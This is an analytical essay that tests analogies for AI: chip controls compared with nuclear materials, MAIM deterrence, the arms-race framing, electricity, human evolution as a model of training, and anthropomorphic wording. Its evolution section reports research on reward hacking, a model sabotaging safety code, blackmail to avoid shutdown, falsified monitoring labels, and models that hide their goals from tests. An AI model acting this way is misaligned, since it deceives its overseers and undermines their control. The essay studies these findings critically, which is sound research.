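This is broadly true of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large, expensive plants. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975, but only nine have it today. Controls on materials only partly explain this, because alliances and treaties also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb. The controls also did not stop every country, and Pakistan built its bomb with the help of centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken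 from the Netherlands.

Chips are a reasonable counterpart to uranium. Developers need many thousands of them to train a leading AI model, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Chips are also easier to control in one respect, because small leaks matter less. A few hundred smuggled chips are too few to train a leading model, whereas a few tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium are enough for a bomb.

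However, smugglers have brought many advanced chips into China despite the export restrictions the United States began imposing in October 2022. A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million of Nvidia's H100s. That could be as much as a third of China's computing capacity. The width of the range suggests how little anyone can see of this trade.

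The smuggling methods also show why chips are harder to police than uranium, which leaves radioactive traces. American prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Bangkok, which sent them on to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to peel stickers off real servers and put them on dummies to fool inspectors. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* adds that local salespeople, who have an incentive to make the sale, often do the checks on buyers.

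A bomb-maker can't use uranium that stays abroad, but Chinese companies can use chips they don't possess. A company in Shenzhen can log in to chips in Malaysia, as an investor explains in Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*. For years this was legal, because the rules covered where a chip went rather than who used it. The US government began to restrict it in late 2026. New rules require licences for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and limit sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*.

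The same article reports that the American government licensed the sale of almost 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Many of these may never have arrived, since the conditions were awkward and Beijing was not keen on the purchases. But by licensing sales on this scale, the American government was not trying to keep advanced chips scarce, so recent experience is a poor test of what strict control could do.

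Two further differences bear directly on the causal relation, and the first concerns substitutes. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese firms supplied 41 percent of China's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share had dropped to 55 percent from about 95 percent in 2022. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has a commercial interest in selling chips, has long warned that the controls would encourage competitors. But Chinese chips are not yet full substitutes. Training a model on them usually takes more time and engineering, according to an analyst quoted by Head Topics. People would also be unlikely to risk prison to smuggle Nvidia's chips if the local ones were just as good.

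The other difference is that physics largely fixes how much uranium a bomb needs, while better methods keep reducing how many chips a given level of AI ability needs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model it had developed at much lower cost than its American rivals. Chips still mattered to DeepSeek, however. In December 2025 The Information reported that it had developed its next model with thousands of smuggled chips.

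Finally, a trained model is a file that, unlike uranium, can be copied. Once somebody publishes or steals it, others can use it without repeating the training. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling chips, acknowledge this problem and borrow only the general logic of nuclear controls.

Comparing AI to encryption software instead of uranium leads to the opposite conclusion. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but people copied the software abroad anyway, and the government had relaxed most of the rules by 2000. To test which analogy fits better, one could track whether the gap between American and Chinese models follows the gap in chips. If Chinese developers keep up with far less computing power, or mainly by copying finished models, AI is spreading more like encryption. Chip smuggling suggests that chips still matter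 a good deal for training. The uranium analogy therefore gives reasonable support to the claim that chip controls slow rivals down, but little to the claim that they can keep a finished model from spreading.

### "Mutual vulnerability deters"

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under this "mutual assured destruction" (MAD), neither could gain by striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a counterpart, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If one state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks at first and eventually with missiles. Under the proposal, states would not try because they would expect this response.

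David Abecassis's essay *Refining MAIM* tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. He wrote it for MIRI, an institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The table applies his conditions to both cases.

| Condition | Nuclear attack | Bid for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can do the forbidden thing without crossing the line | Launching the weapons crosses it | Many small steps might get there |
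| Rivals can see the line being crossed | Satellites and radar detect missiles | Data centres are visible, better algorithms are not |
| States can say where the line is | Fairly easily | "Fully automated AI research" is one suggestion |
| The threat is feasible | Submarines survive a first strike | Sabotage may only cause delay |
| The threat is believable | A country under attack has little left to lose | The saboteur risks starting a war |
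| The cost outweighs the gain | Destroyed cities outweigh almost anything | A delay may not outweigh hopes of dominance |
| Leaders respond to costs | Mostly | Probably, unless they fear losing the race more |

The condition about costs and gains can be made more exact. Let G be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, s the chance that sabotage stops the project, and K everything the state would lose by trying, including wasted money and damage from attacks. Compared with stopping, going ahead looks worthwhile if

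(1 − s) × G > K

If sabotage has a 90 percent chance of success, K must be at least a tenth of G to deter. Under MAD, K was the destruction of the country. Under MAIM, K might be some wrecked data centres, while G might be lasting dominance over the world. Abecassis concludes that saboteurs would probably have to threaten much more than the AI project, which would make a wider war more likely. The formula also assumes that stopping is safe, but a state that expects its rival to carry on has even more reason to go ahead.

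Political scientists at RAND, an American research organisation, raised a related objection that a state loses roughly as much by halting its project as it would if somebody sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that threats could still be useful if they made a determined state spend money on protection or avoid the most dangerous methods. This is plausible, but it is weaker than the claim that mutual vulnerability will prevent the attempt.

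The other main dispute is over how well rivals can observe each other's AI work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government might mistake a harmless national computing project for a bid for dominance and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough in algorithms, much as DeepSeek surprised American officials. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threats of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs to know what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to sabotage it.

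Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, but poor visibility is also a reason to doubt that MAIM would make a race safe. They also think that deterrence can survive some vagueness. The United States has never said exactly what would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has knocked out its power grid with a cyberattack. For AI, they suggest drawing the line at the point where large numbers of AI systems design their successors without human help. But AI already assists with this research, so full automation may arrive gradually.

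Even MAIM's supporters do not base it on the comparison with MAD. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and a co-author, argues that retaliation would be less reliable than under MAD, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that neither objection matters, because MAIM relies on striking first rather than striking back. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and instead compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

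This answers the objection but gives up most of the support the Cold War seemed to provide. Mutual assured destruction was fairly stable because a country could wait until it had certainly been attacked and still respond. A country relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, so it has reason to hurry when the evidence is unclear.

Nuclear deterrence and MAIM also treat protection differently. Cold War governments hid missiles in submarines so that nobody could destroy them all at once, but in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they agreed to leave their cities mostly undefended. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the treaty as an example of the effort that deterrence required. MAIM would leave data centres exposed, as the treaty left cities. RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history in *The AGI Rideout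 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, much as it once protected its missiles. Both comparisons are possible because a data centre is valuable, like a city, and a possible threat, like a missile. We can't tell from the Cold War which similarity matters more.

Past sabotage of nuclear programmes is a closer source for the analogy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions Allied sabotage of the German bomb project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran, and American cyberattacks on North Korea. Germany never came close to building a bomb, though its project had other problems. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. North Korea still has nuclear weapons. None of these countries, except perhaps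 North Korea, could have retaliated with a nuclear strike at the time, whereas the United States and China both could.

Abecassis has also taken part in exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides down, but he had yet to see sabotage stop either one. A simple model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* has a similar result. If the two countries play only once, sabotage is the best choice for each regardless of what the other does, although both would grow more if they cooperated. The threat of sabotage does not make sabotage unnecessary in either the exercises or the model, whereas the threat of nuclear war is supposed to make fighting one unnecessary.

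In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives rough odds for the whole chain of events, assuming America leads. He estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would carry out serious sabotage, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that America would back down. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a fairly persuasive story can still be unlikely as a whole.

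The clearest rival analogy is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Iraq responded by putting more people and money into a secret weapons programme, which it had not completed when the Gulf War began ten years later. One could test which analogy fits AI better by watching how a government responds to the first serious threats or acts of sabotage. If it slows down and accepts inspectors, mutual vulnerability is working roughly as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but if it moves its computers underground and says less about them, Osirak is the better guide. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the two powers rely on restraint and mutual assurances instead of threats.

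### Does talk of an arms race change minds?

Politicians and journalists often say that America and China are in an "AI arms race". The scholars whom Hatz reviewed mostly reject the term for AI as a whole, because AI is not a weapon, though they accept that there may be an arms race in its military uses. The phrase suggests that falling behind is dangerous and that somebody can win. President Trump made the second point in September 2026 when he said, "Whoever wins AI wins." In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth prefers the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and both die if neither swerves, so a driver determined to win may cause the crash.

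In the best-known experiment on such messages, run in 2019 for GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told all their American respondents that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some respondents then read a short news article. In one version, a security official urged America to stay ahead of China. In another, Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. In a third, Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to humanity's common good. All respondents then said whether America should invest more in military AI and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China.

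Only Musk's warning made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The official's call to stay ahead did little, perhaps because respondents had already read about the race. Hawking's article also warned of war but had little effect, so the danger of war alone can't explain the effect of Musk's warning. Respondents also did not treat the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so a person's view of one policy barely predicted their view of the other.

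We can learn little from the experiment about the effect of the phrase "arms race", because every respondent read it. Measuring that effect would require another group who read about the same spending described as, say, "competition". Nor did the experiment show a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons to some respondents and not to others. The answers were also collected before ChatGPT was released, when most people had thought much less about AI.

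Evidence about governments is no more conclusive. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an American executive order of November 2025 described its AI programme as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. By then the United States had been restricting China's access to chips for three years, so the comparison may only have justified a rivalry that officials already wanted to pursue. As with Johnson's advisers in 1965, we would need records of private discussions to tell whether it did more than that. The comparison could still matter a great deal. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM can work only if the important people already believe in it, so persuading them that AI is like the bomb would be part of making it work.

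### The comparison with electricity

Economists call electricity and the steam engine general-purpose technologies because people found uses for them almost everywhere. If AI is like electricity, being first matters less than using it well. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. Owners had to redesign their factories before they benefited much. No country used an early lead in electricity to disarm the others. Governments dealt with fires and shocks through wiring codes, inspections and insurance.

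Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI resembles nuclear technology in its worst risks and an industrial technology in its ordinary effects. He offers five tests of whether AI is following the path of earlier technologies: whether progress remains predictable; whether AI is kept from improving itself without human oversight; whether audits and incident reports reduce harm; whether computing power, energy and data continue to limit developers; and whether workers, schools and courts can adapt within years.

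Some of these tests do not help to choose between electricity and the bomb. A continuing shortage of chips, for example, fits either comparison, because uranium supply also limited bomb-makers. The tests on self-improvement and audits are more informative. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, a lead of a few months could become impossible to close, which is the main reason for comparing superintelligence with a decisive weapon. If progress spreads to competitors within months and most of the advantage goes to whoever puts AI to good use, electricity is the better guide to rivalry between states.

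Makrehchi judged in 2025 that most uses of AI still fitted the familiar pattern. That judgement could soon be out of date, because several leading companies are openly trying to automate their own research. The pattern may also fit some questions about AI and not others. AI could spread through offices and factories much as electricity did and still help a small group to make a biological weapon. Even if wiring codes are a good model for preventing most of AI's ordinary accidents, they would be a poor model for preventing a biological attack, because inspectors could learn from one house fire before the next, but a single attack could be catastrophic.

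## Human evolution as a model for training AI

The danger from advanced AI will depend partly on what it tries to do, which developers don't choose directly. They start with a neural network, whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program then repeatedly changes the weights to raise the network's score on some target. Many people who fear that the finished system could pursue something other than that target argue from human evolution, in roughly five steps.

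1. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes.
2. The people it produced want food, sex, friends and status, and seldom think about their genes.
3. For most of human history, people who pursued those things usually passed on their genes as well.
4. People then became able to change their surroundings, and they invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.
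5. In the same way, an AI that scores well in training may want something other than the training target, and nobody may notice until its surroundings or abilities change.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave researchers much of the vocabulary for this problem. They call natural selection and training "base optimizers", processes that search for a design that scores well on some measure. Sometimes the design is an optimizer too, because it compares possible actions and picks the one that best serves its own aim. Most plants only follow responses that selection built into them, but people make plans, and a plan not to have children can be good by the planner's own standards. In a footnote, Hubinger and his colleagues call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and say they don't expect it to survive intense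 scrutiny.

Others have relied more heavily on the evolution analogy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that optimising for even a very exact and simple target does not produce a mind that pursues it, and gave humans as his example. He and Nate Soares repeated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* presents evolution as the book's warning to anyone who expects that selecting friendly responses will produce a friendly AI. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used food as an example, saying that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat well, but that people then invented Oreos.

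People draw two conclusions from this history: that an AI's aims may differ from its training target, and that its abilities will suddenly outrun whatever good aims it has, as human abilities outran natural selection. Either could be true without the other, and they rest on quite different evidence.

### Why training might produce aims at all

A network could score well by following a large set of fixed habits, as a plant does, without aiming at anything. Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to show why training might produce a planner instead. Suppose a system must cope with N different situations, each of which needs its own response. Training can do a total amount P of narrowing down, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. It can spend all of P on building in habits, or spend part of it, f(x), on building a system that does x bits of narrowing down for itself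 in whatever situation it meets. The total applied to each situation is then

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, using invented figures, that training supplies P = 1,000 bits of optimization, and that f(10) = 500 of them are needed to build a planner that adds 10 bits in every situation. The remaining bits go into habits and are divided among the situations. With 10 situations, habits alone give 100 bits per situation and a planner gives 60, so habits do better. With 1,000 situations, habits give 1 bit and a planner gives 10.5. The model is crude, as the paper that introduced it acknowledges, but it makes it plausible that training for a varied world will tend to produce systems that plan.

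A planner could still have the right aim. To explain how it might get a wrong one, Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI that learns to find the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward, so training cannot favour either aim based on results. Which one the AI has learned becomes apparent only in a maze with blue doors and red furniture.

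This is the causal relation behind the conclusion about aims. A process that selects only by results cannot distinguish two aims that have led to the same results so far. Natural selection could not distinguish a desire for sex from a desire for descendants until contraception made their results differ. The same is true of any training that rewards only outward behaviour. The argument about doors doesn't mention evolution, however, and would be just as strong if nobody had ever used contraception.

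### Two ways to match evolution with training

Critics of the analogy mostly object to how it matches evolution to training. Selection over many generations and learning within one lifetime both shape humans, and either could correspond to training.

| Human evolution | If selection matches training | If one lifetime matches training |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training updates | Developers' work on the design |
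| Reproductive success | Reward, the score that training raises | Whatever the developers want |
| Genome | Weights | Architecture, learning rule and reward |
| Learning within one life | What the finished system learns in use | Training updates |
| Adult brain | The finished system at work | Weights |

The argument from contraception uses the middle column. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued for the right-hand column in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means AI with general, human-like abilities. He accepts that one algorithm edits another in both cases. Gradient descent, the usual training method, edits a program that plays Pac-Man, and natural selection edited the brain. But Byrnes expects AGI to run a learning algorithm that lets it read a book and understand the subject better afterwards, and people have designed every well-known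 learning algorithm without an automated search like the one that produced the brain. On this view, developers fill the role of natural selection when they write the algorithm, and a training run is more like a childhood than like evolution.

Byrnes's premise is less secure than it was in 2021. Some researchers have long wanted to automate the search for learning algorithms, and AI systems now do some of the research at the companies that build them. But the right-hand column fits today's systems better in one respect. Selection changes DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas training sets a network's weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves pointed out this difference. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify each of the brain's connections. It can encode a taste for sugar and a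 way of learning, but not many detailed opinions.

Natural selection could not have given humans a wish to maximise "inclusive genetic fitness", the technical name for success in passing on genes, including through relatives, because biologists only worked out that concept in the 1960s. A language model, by contrast, has already processed many descriptions of honesty before developers begin training it to be honest. Defenders of the analogy reply that understanding a goal isn't the same as wanting it, and that biologists who understand fitness use contraception too. That is true, but selection shaped human brains before any of them contained the concept of fitness, whereas training can attach reward to a concept of honesty that the network already contains.

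*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), by the researcher Quintin Pope, follows up this line of criticism and focuses on the claim about sudden abilities. Pope agrees with Byrnes that learning within one life is the better source for questions about aims, because it shows how particular rewards lead a particular brain to value things.

The worry remains if AI training is compared to learning within a single lifetime instead of to evolution. Byrnes imagines evolution as a designer who gave people taste buds and curiosity that suited the world she knew. She would be surprised to find them drinking cola and satisfying their curiosity with video games. Developers who choose a reward for an AI could be just as surprised by how it behaves. Childhood also gives mixed evidence about whether learners adopt their teachers' aims, since some children come to care about what their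 parents praise and others learn not to get caught.

### Replies and a rival

Some objections to the analogy are weaker. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues, among other things, that evolution is not a person and has no goals that people could have departed from. But the essay also accepts that the argument can be restated by treating reproductive success as a score, and a training target is only a score too. Critics also say that evolution rewarded people only rarely, whereas developers can reward an AI at every step. Frequent rewards do give developers more control, but helpfulness and honesty are much harder to score than grandchildren are to count.

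Another objection is that most people want children. The book's online supplement, *A lot of people want kids*, replies that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. People compete far harder for promotions and university places than for chances to donate to sperm banks, which have to pay their donors. Most tyrants didn't use their power to have thousands of children. This is good evidence that human aims differ from reproductive success. It is less clear that the difference has reduced reproductive success much so far, since there are more than 8 billion people. Birth rates are falling, but natural selection is still acting on people who have contraception.

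The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed animal breeding as a better source for the analogy. Breeders, like AI developers but unlike natural selection, choose what to select for and can watch for trouble. In 1959 Soviet scientists began breeding silver foxes for tameness, and within a few decades many of the animals sought human company. Christiano thinks that people bred the same way for friendliness and accepting correction would probably have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. But he expects the method to fail at some level far beyond human ability. A fox also cannot pretend to be tame, because it never understands what the breeder is selecting for.

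Analogies with breeding and human evolution support opposite conclusions about whether selecting for good behaviour produces good aims. Choosing between them requires training an AI to behave well and then putting it in a situation unlike any in its training. There was little evidence of this kind when Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019, but there is a good deal now.

### Trained systems in new situations

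The first clear examples came from simple games. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues published experiments with CoinRun, a game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI player still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Much as in the example of the red doors, its abilities carried over to the new levels but its apparent aim did not. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Natural selection could not make a similar correction, because it has no foresight and could not add contraception to the ancestral environment.

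In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating. Its researchers gave a model information about how to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks that it could pass without solving. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including sabotaging code for safety research. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who now works at Anthropic, treats this result as evidence that bad aims can arise without anyone intending them.

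That study also found a remedy, called inoculation prompting. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable for this exercise, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The rewards were the same in both cases, so what the model learned from them must have depended on how the instructions described the task. Natural selection has no equivalent of these instructions, so nothing in the contraception story suggests that this remedy might work.

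In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training good behaviour and measured how far each one carried over. Their main tests used fictional dilemmas in which a model acting on its own could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. When they trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant had behaved well, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more of this data to about 1 percent.

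Training on near copies of the test shows little about new situations, so the researchers also trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This produced the same improvement with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader audit than the models trained on near copies. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 percent instead of 1 percent.

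In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, improvements from training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized models from one company, and they don't fully understand why their methods work. Still, they found much the same split between two Anthropic products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained on near copies of the test, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

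Later results have been mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not optimised for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new faults and found leading models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and putting false labels on data meant for monitoring AI.

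Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies the internal workings of models, has found that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also saw most of the obvious methods fail to generalize, and Lindsey's account suggests that the successes they did have were still not typical seven months later.

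Taken together, the experiments establish that an AI's apparent aims can differ from its training target. They do so more directly than human evolution ever could, and so the analogy no longer adds any evidence for that claim. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the same point, and it seems right. What Yudkowsky and Soares need is the stronger claim that training will almost inevitably produce the wrong aims in a very capable system. The experiments don't support anything so general, because the outcome varied widely with the method, from 15 percent down to 1 percent on the same test. Nor can human evolution support it, because it is a single case in which nobody varied the method. (Some researchers explain the results by the human-like characters that models learn from text, which would be another difference from natural selection.)

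### "Abilities will suddenly outrun good aims"

Human brains evolved without being selected for astrophysics, yet people can do it. Our ancestors made stone tools for hundreds of thousands of years, and then people built cities, computers and rockets within a few thousand years, while human genes hardly changed. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky stresses that contraception appeared during this same recent period of rapid change. He expects AI to gain many abilities at once too, which could break several of the conditions that had kept it safe. Soares named this scenario the "sharp left turn".

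Pope accepts that the burst happened but attributes it to a condition that AI training lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies, and selection only slightly changes the genes of the next generation. If a brain adjusts itself once a second, it makes nearly 800 million adjustments in a 25-year generation, while selection makes one. When language and culture let people pass on what they had learned, human abilities increased rapidly. AI training doesn't lose learning in this way, because each update changes the weights directly and the next update builds on it. Pope argues that to reproduce the human case, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose goals left out human values, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

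Pope's account of prehistory may be too neat. Many animals teach their young or leave them useful things, such as a beaver's dam. If passing on more had been so valuable, it is odd that only humans discovered how. Defenders of the analogy also object to his standard of proof. They say that if understanding why something happened once were a reason to ignore it, people would have to throw out most historical comparisons. Pope answers that a past event is a guide to a new one only if both have the same causes. His view fits better with the criteria of Bartha and Norton, who both ask what produced the outcome in the source.

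Since Pope wrote, developers have built models that reason at length before they answer, and some people think this brings AI closer to the human case again. While working on a task, such a model can figure out things it did not learn in training. But most of this disappears after the task unless somebody saves it or trains a model on it, so developers still have some control over what accumulates.

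IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, published in December 2026. OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, the skill that the first stage of training develops, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general ability. Reinforcement learning can therefore add a lot of ability quickly. However, these gains appeared over about a year, and they came from the developers' own training rather than from a learner inside the model that had escaped that training.

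Kaplan's figures don't show aims getting worse as abilities rise, either. On Anthropic's automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, its recent models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from smallest to largest. Kaplan warned that larger models are also better at recognising tests, which makes the trend harder to interpret. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, and that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. So recognising a test does not always make a model look safer than it is.

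None of this rules out a sudden change later. The trend covers only four models from one company, and a model that had learned to hide its aims well would also get a good score. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading that reasoning. Human evolution shows, as many other histories do, that a long period of steady behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will continue. But it gives no good estimate of when a change would come or how likely it is, because the process behind the human burst has no close counterpart in training.

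Hubinger's current worry is much more specific. He considers today's models fairly well aligned, but expects companies to train future ones on long real-world projects, such as running a business. Money and influence help a system succeed at such projects, and training on them may favour systems with lasting goals of their own. Those systems would have reason to behave well during training to protect their goals, and rewarding good results would then no longer change those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe from this at 20 to 25 percent, and in late 2025 he still considered it the most serious danger. Each step is a claim about training, so researchers can test it without settling what happened to our ancestors. Hubinger wants them to start now by deliberately building models with this fault, while models are still weak enough to study safely.

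## AI systems as human-like agents

Some people compare the training of an AI system to human evolution. More often, people compare the trained system to a person. Newspapers report that a chatbot "thinks", "lies" or "wants" something, and readers may not notice that this is a comparison.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit of treating AI systems as human-like to how readily people see minds in things. In a classic experiment, people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described a chase, with fear and an escape. Chatbots encourage the habit more strongly than shapes do, because until recently only people could keep up a varied conversation. Grammar may also encourage it, since a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" casts the program as a speaker, and such verbs are hard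 to avoid when writing about these systems.

Freire and colleagues think that describing AI in human terms influences both how people understand it and what they allow it to do. Researchers can test this claim about readers by changing the wording. Whether an AI system behaves like a person is a separate question, because human-like wording could leave readers' opinions unchanged and still be a good or bad guide to what the system will do.

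### Does human-like wording change opinions?

The most thorough test so far is by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They recruited Americans online and gave each person one of five reading packets. Four packets came from two sets of neutral articles, one about large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and one about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content, one describing the systems in human-like terms and the other in plain terms. The fifth packet was unedited and warned of catastrophe.

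| Packet | Participants | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do" |
| Language models, plain | 162 | "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | "smart engines" |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | "complex sets of algorithms" |
| Warnings of danger | 97 | AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons" |

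Of the 900 people who took part, these 815 passed a reading test. Before and after reading, they answered five groups of questions. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for some harm. They also said whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI would replace human workers such as doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers drew 13 measures from the answers.

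An ordinary significance test can't show that there is no effect, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be with and without an effect. The same ratio determines whether a likeness is evidence for a conclusion. A Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results are seven times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Someone who began with even odds should then be about 88 percent confident that it makes no difference.

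When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will teach as well as human teachers. The results were less decisive for language models alone. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the one about teachers.

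People who read the warnings had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). Because a single reading session changed these opinions, inattention is a less likely explanation for the null results for wording.

But the warnings did not clearly change every opinion. Even in this group, the evidence on losing control of AI was inconclusive, and the combined measure of views about replacing workers favoured no change. If several pages about catastrophe don't clearly change an opinion, it is not surprising that replacing "think" with "mechanisms" doesn't either. The null results are therefore most informative for the two opinions that the warnings did change. One of these was about safety testing, where the questions differed before and after the reading, which could explain part of the shift.

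Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of someone chatting with a chatbot. After reading the warnings, people used more human-like language in their descriptions. The researchers call this strong evidence, but the Bayes factor is only 2.7, and they call a similar factor weak elsewhere in the study.

Two earlier experiments had similar results. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, and people trusted the products described in human-like terms no more overall than those described plainly. The kind of product seemed to matter more. John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy (2025) gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that called it either "trustworthy", a word people normally use of each other, or "reliable". The label did not significantly affect how people judged particular driving scenarios. But those who read "trustworthy" rated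 the technology as easier to use and more benevolent, so a word can affect people's impression of a product without affecting their decisions about it. In the experiments on presidents who cited Munich, the analogy also affected opinions of the president more than support for the policy.

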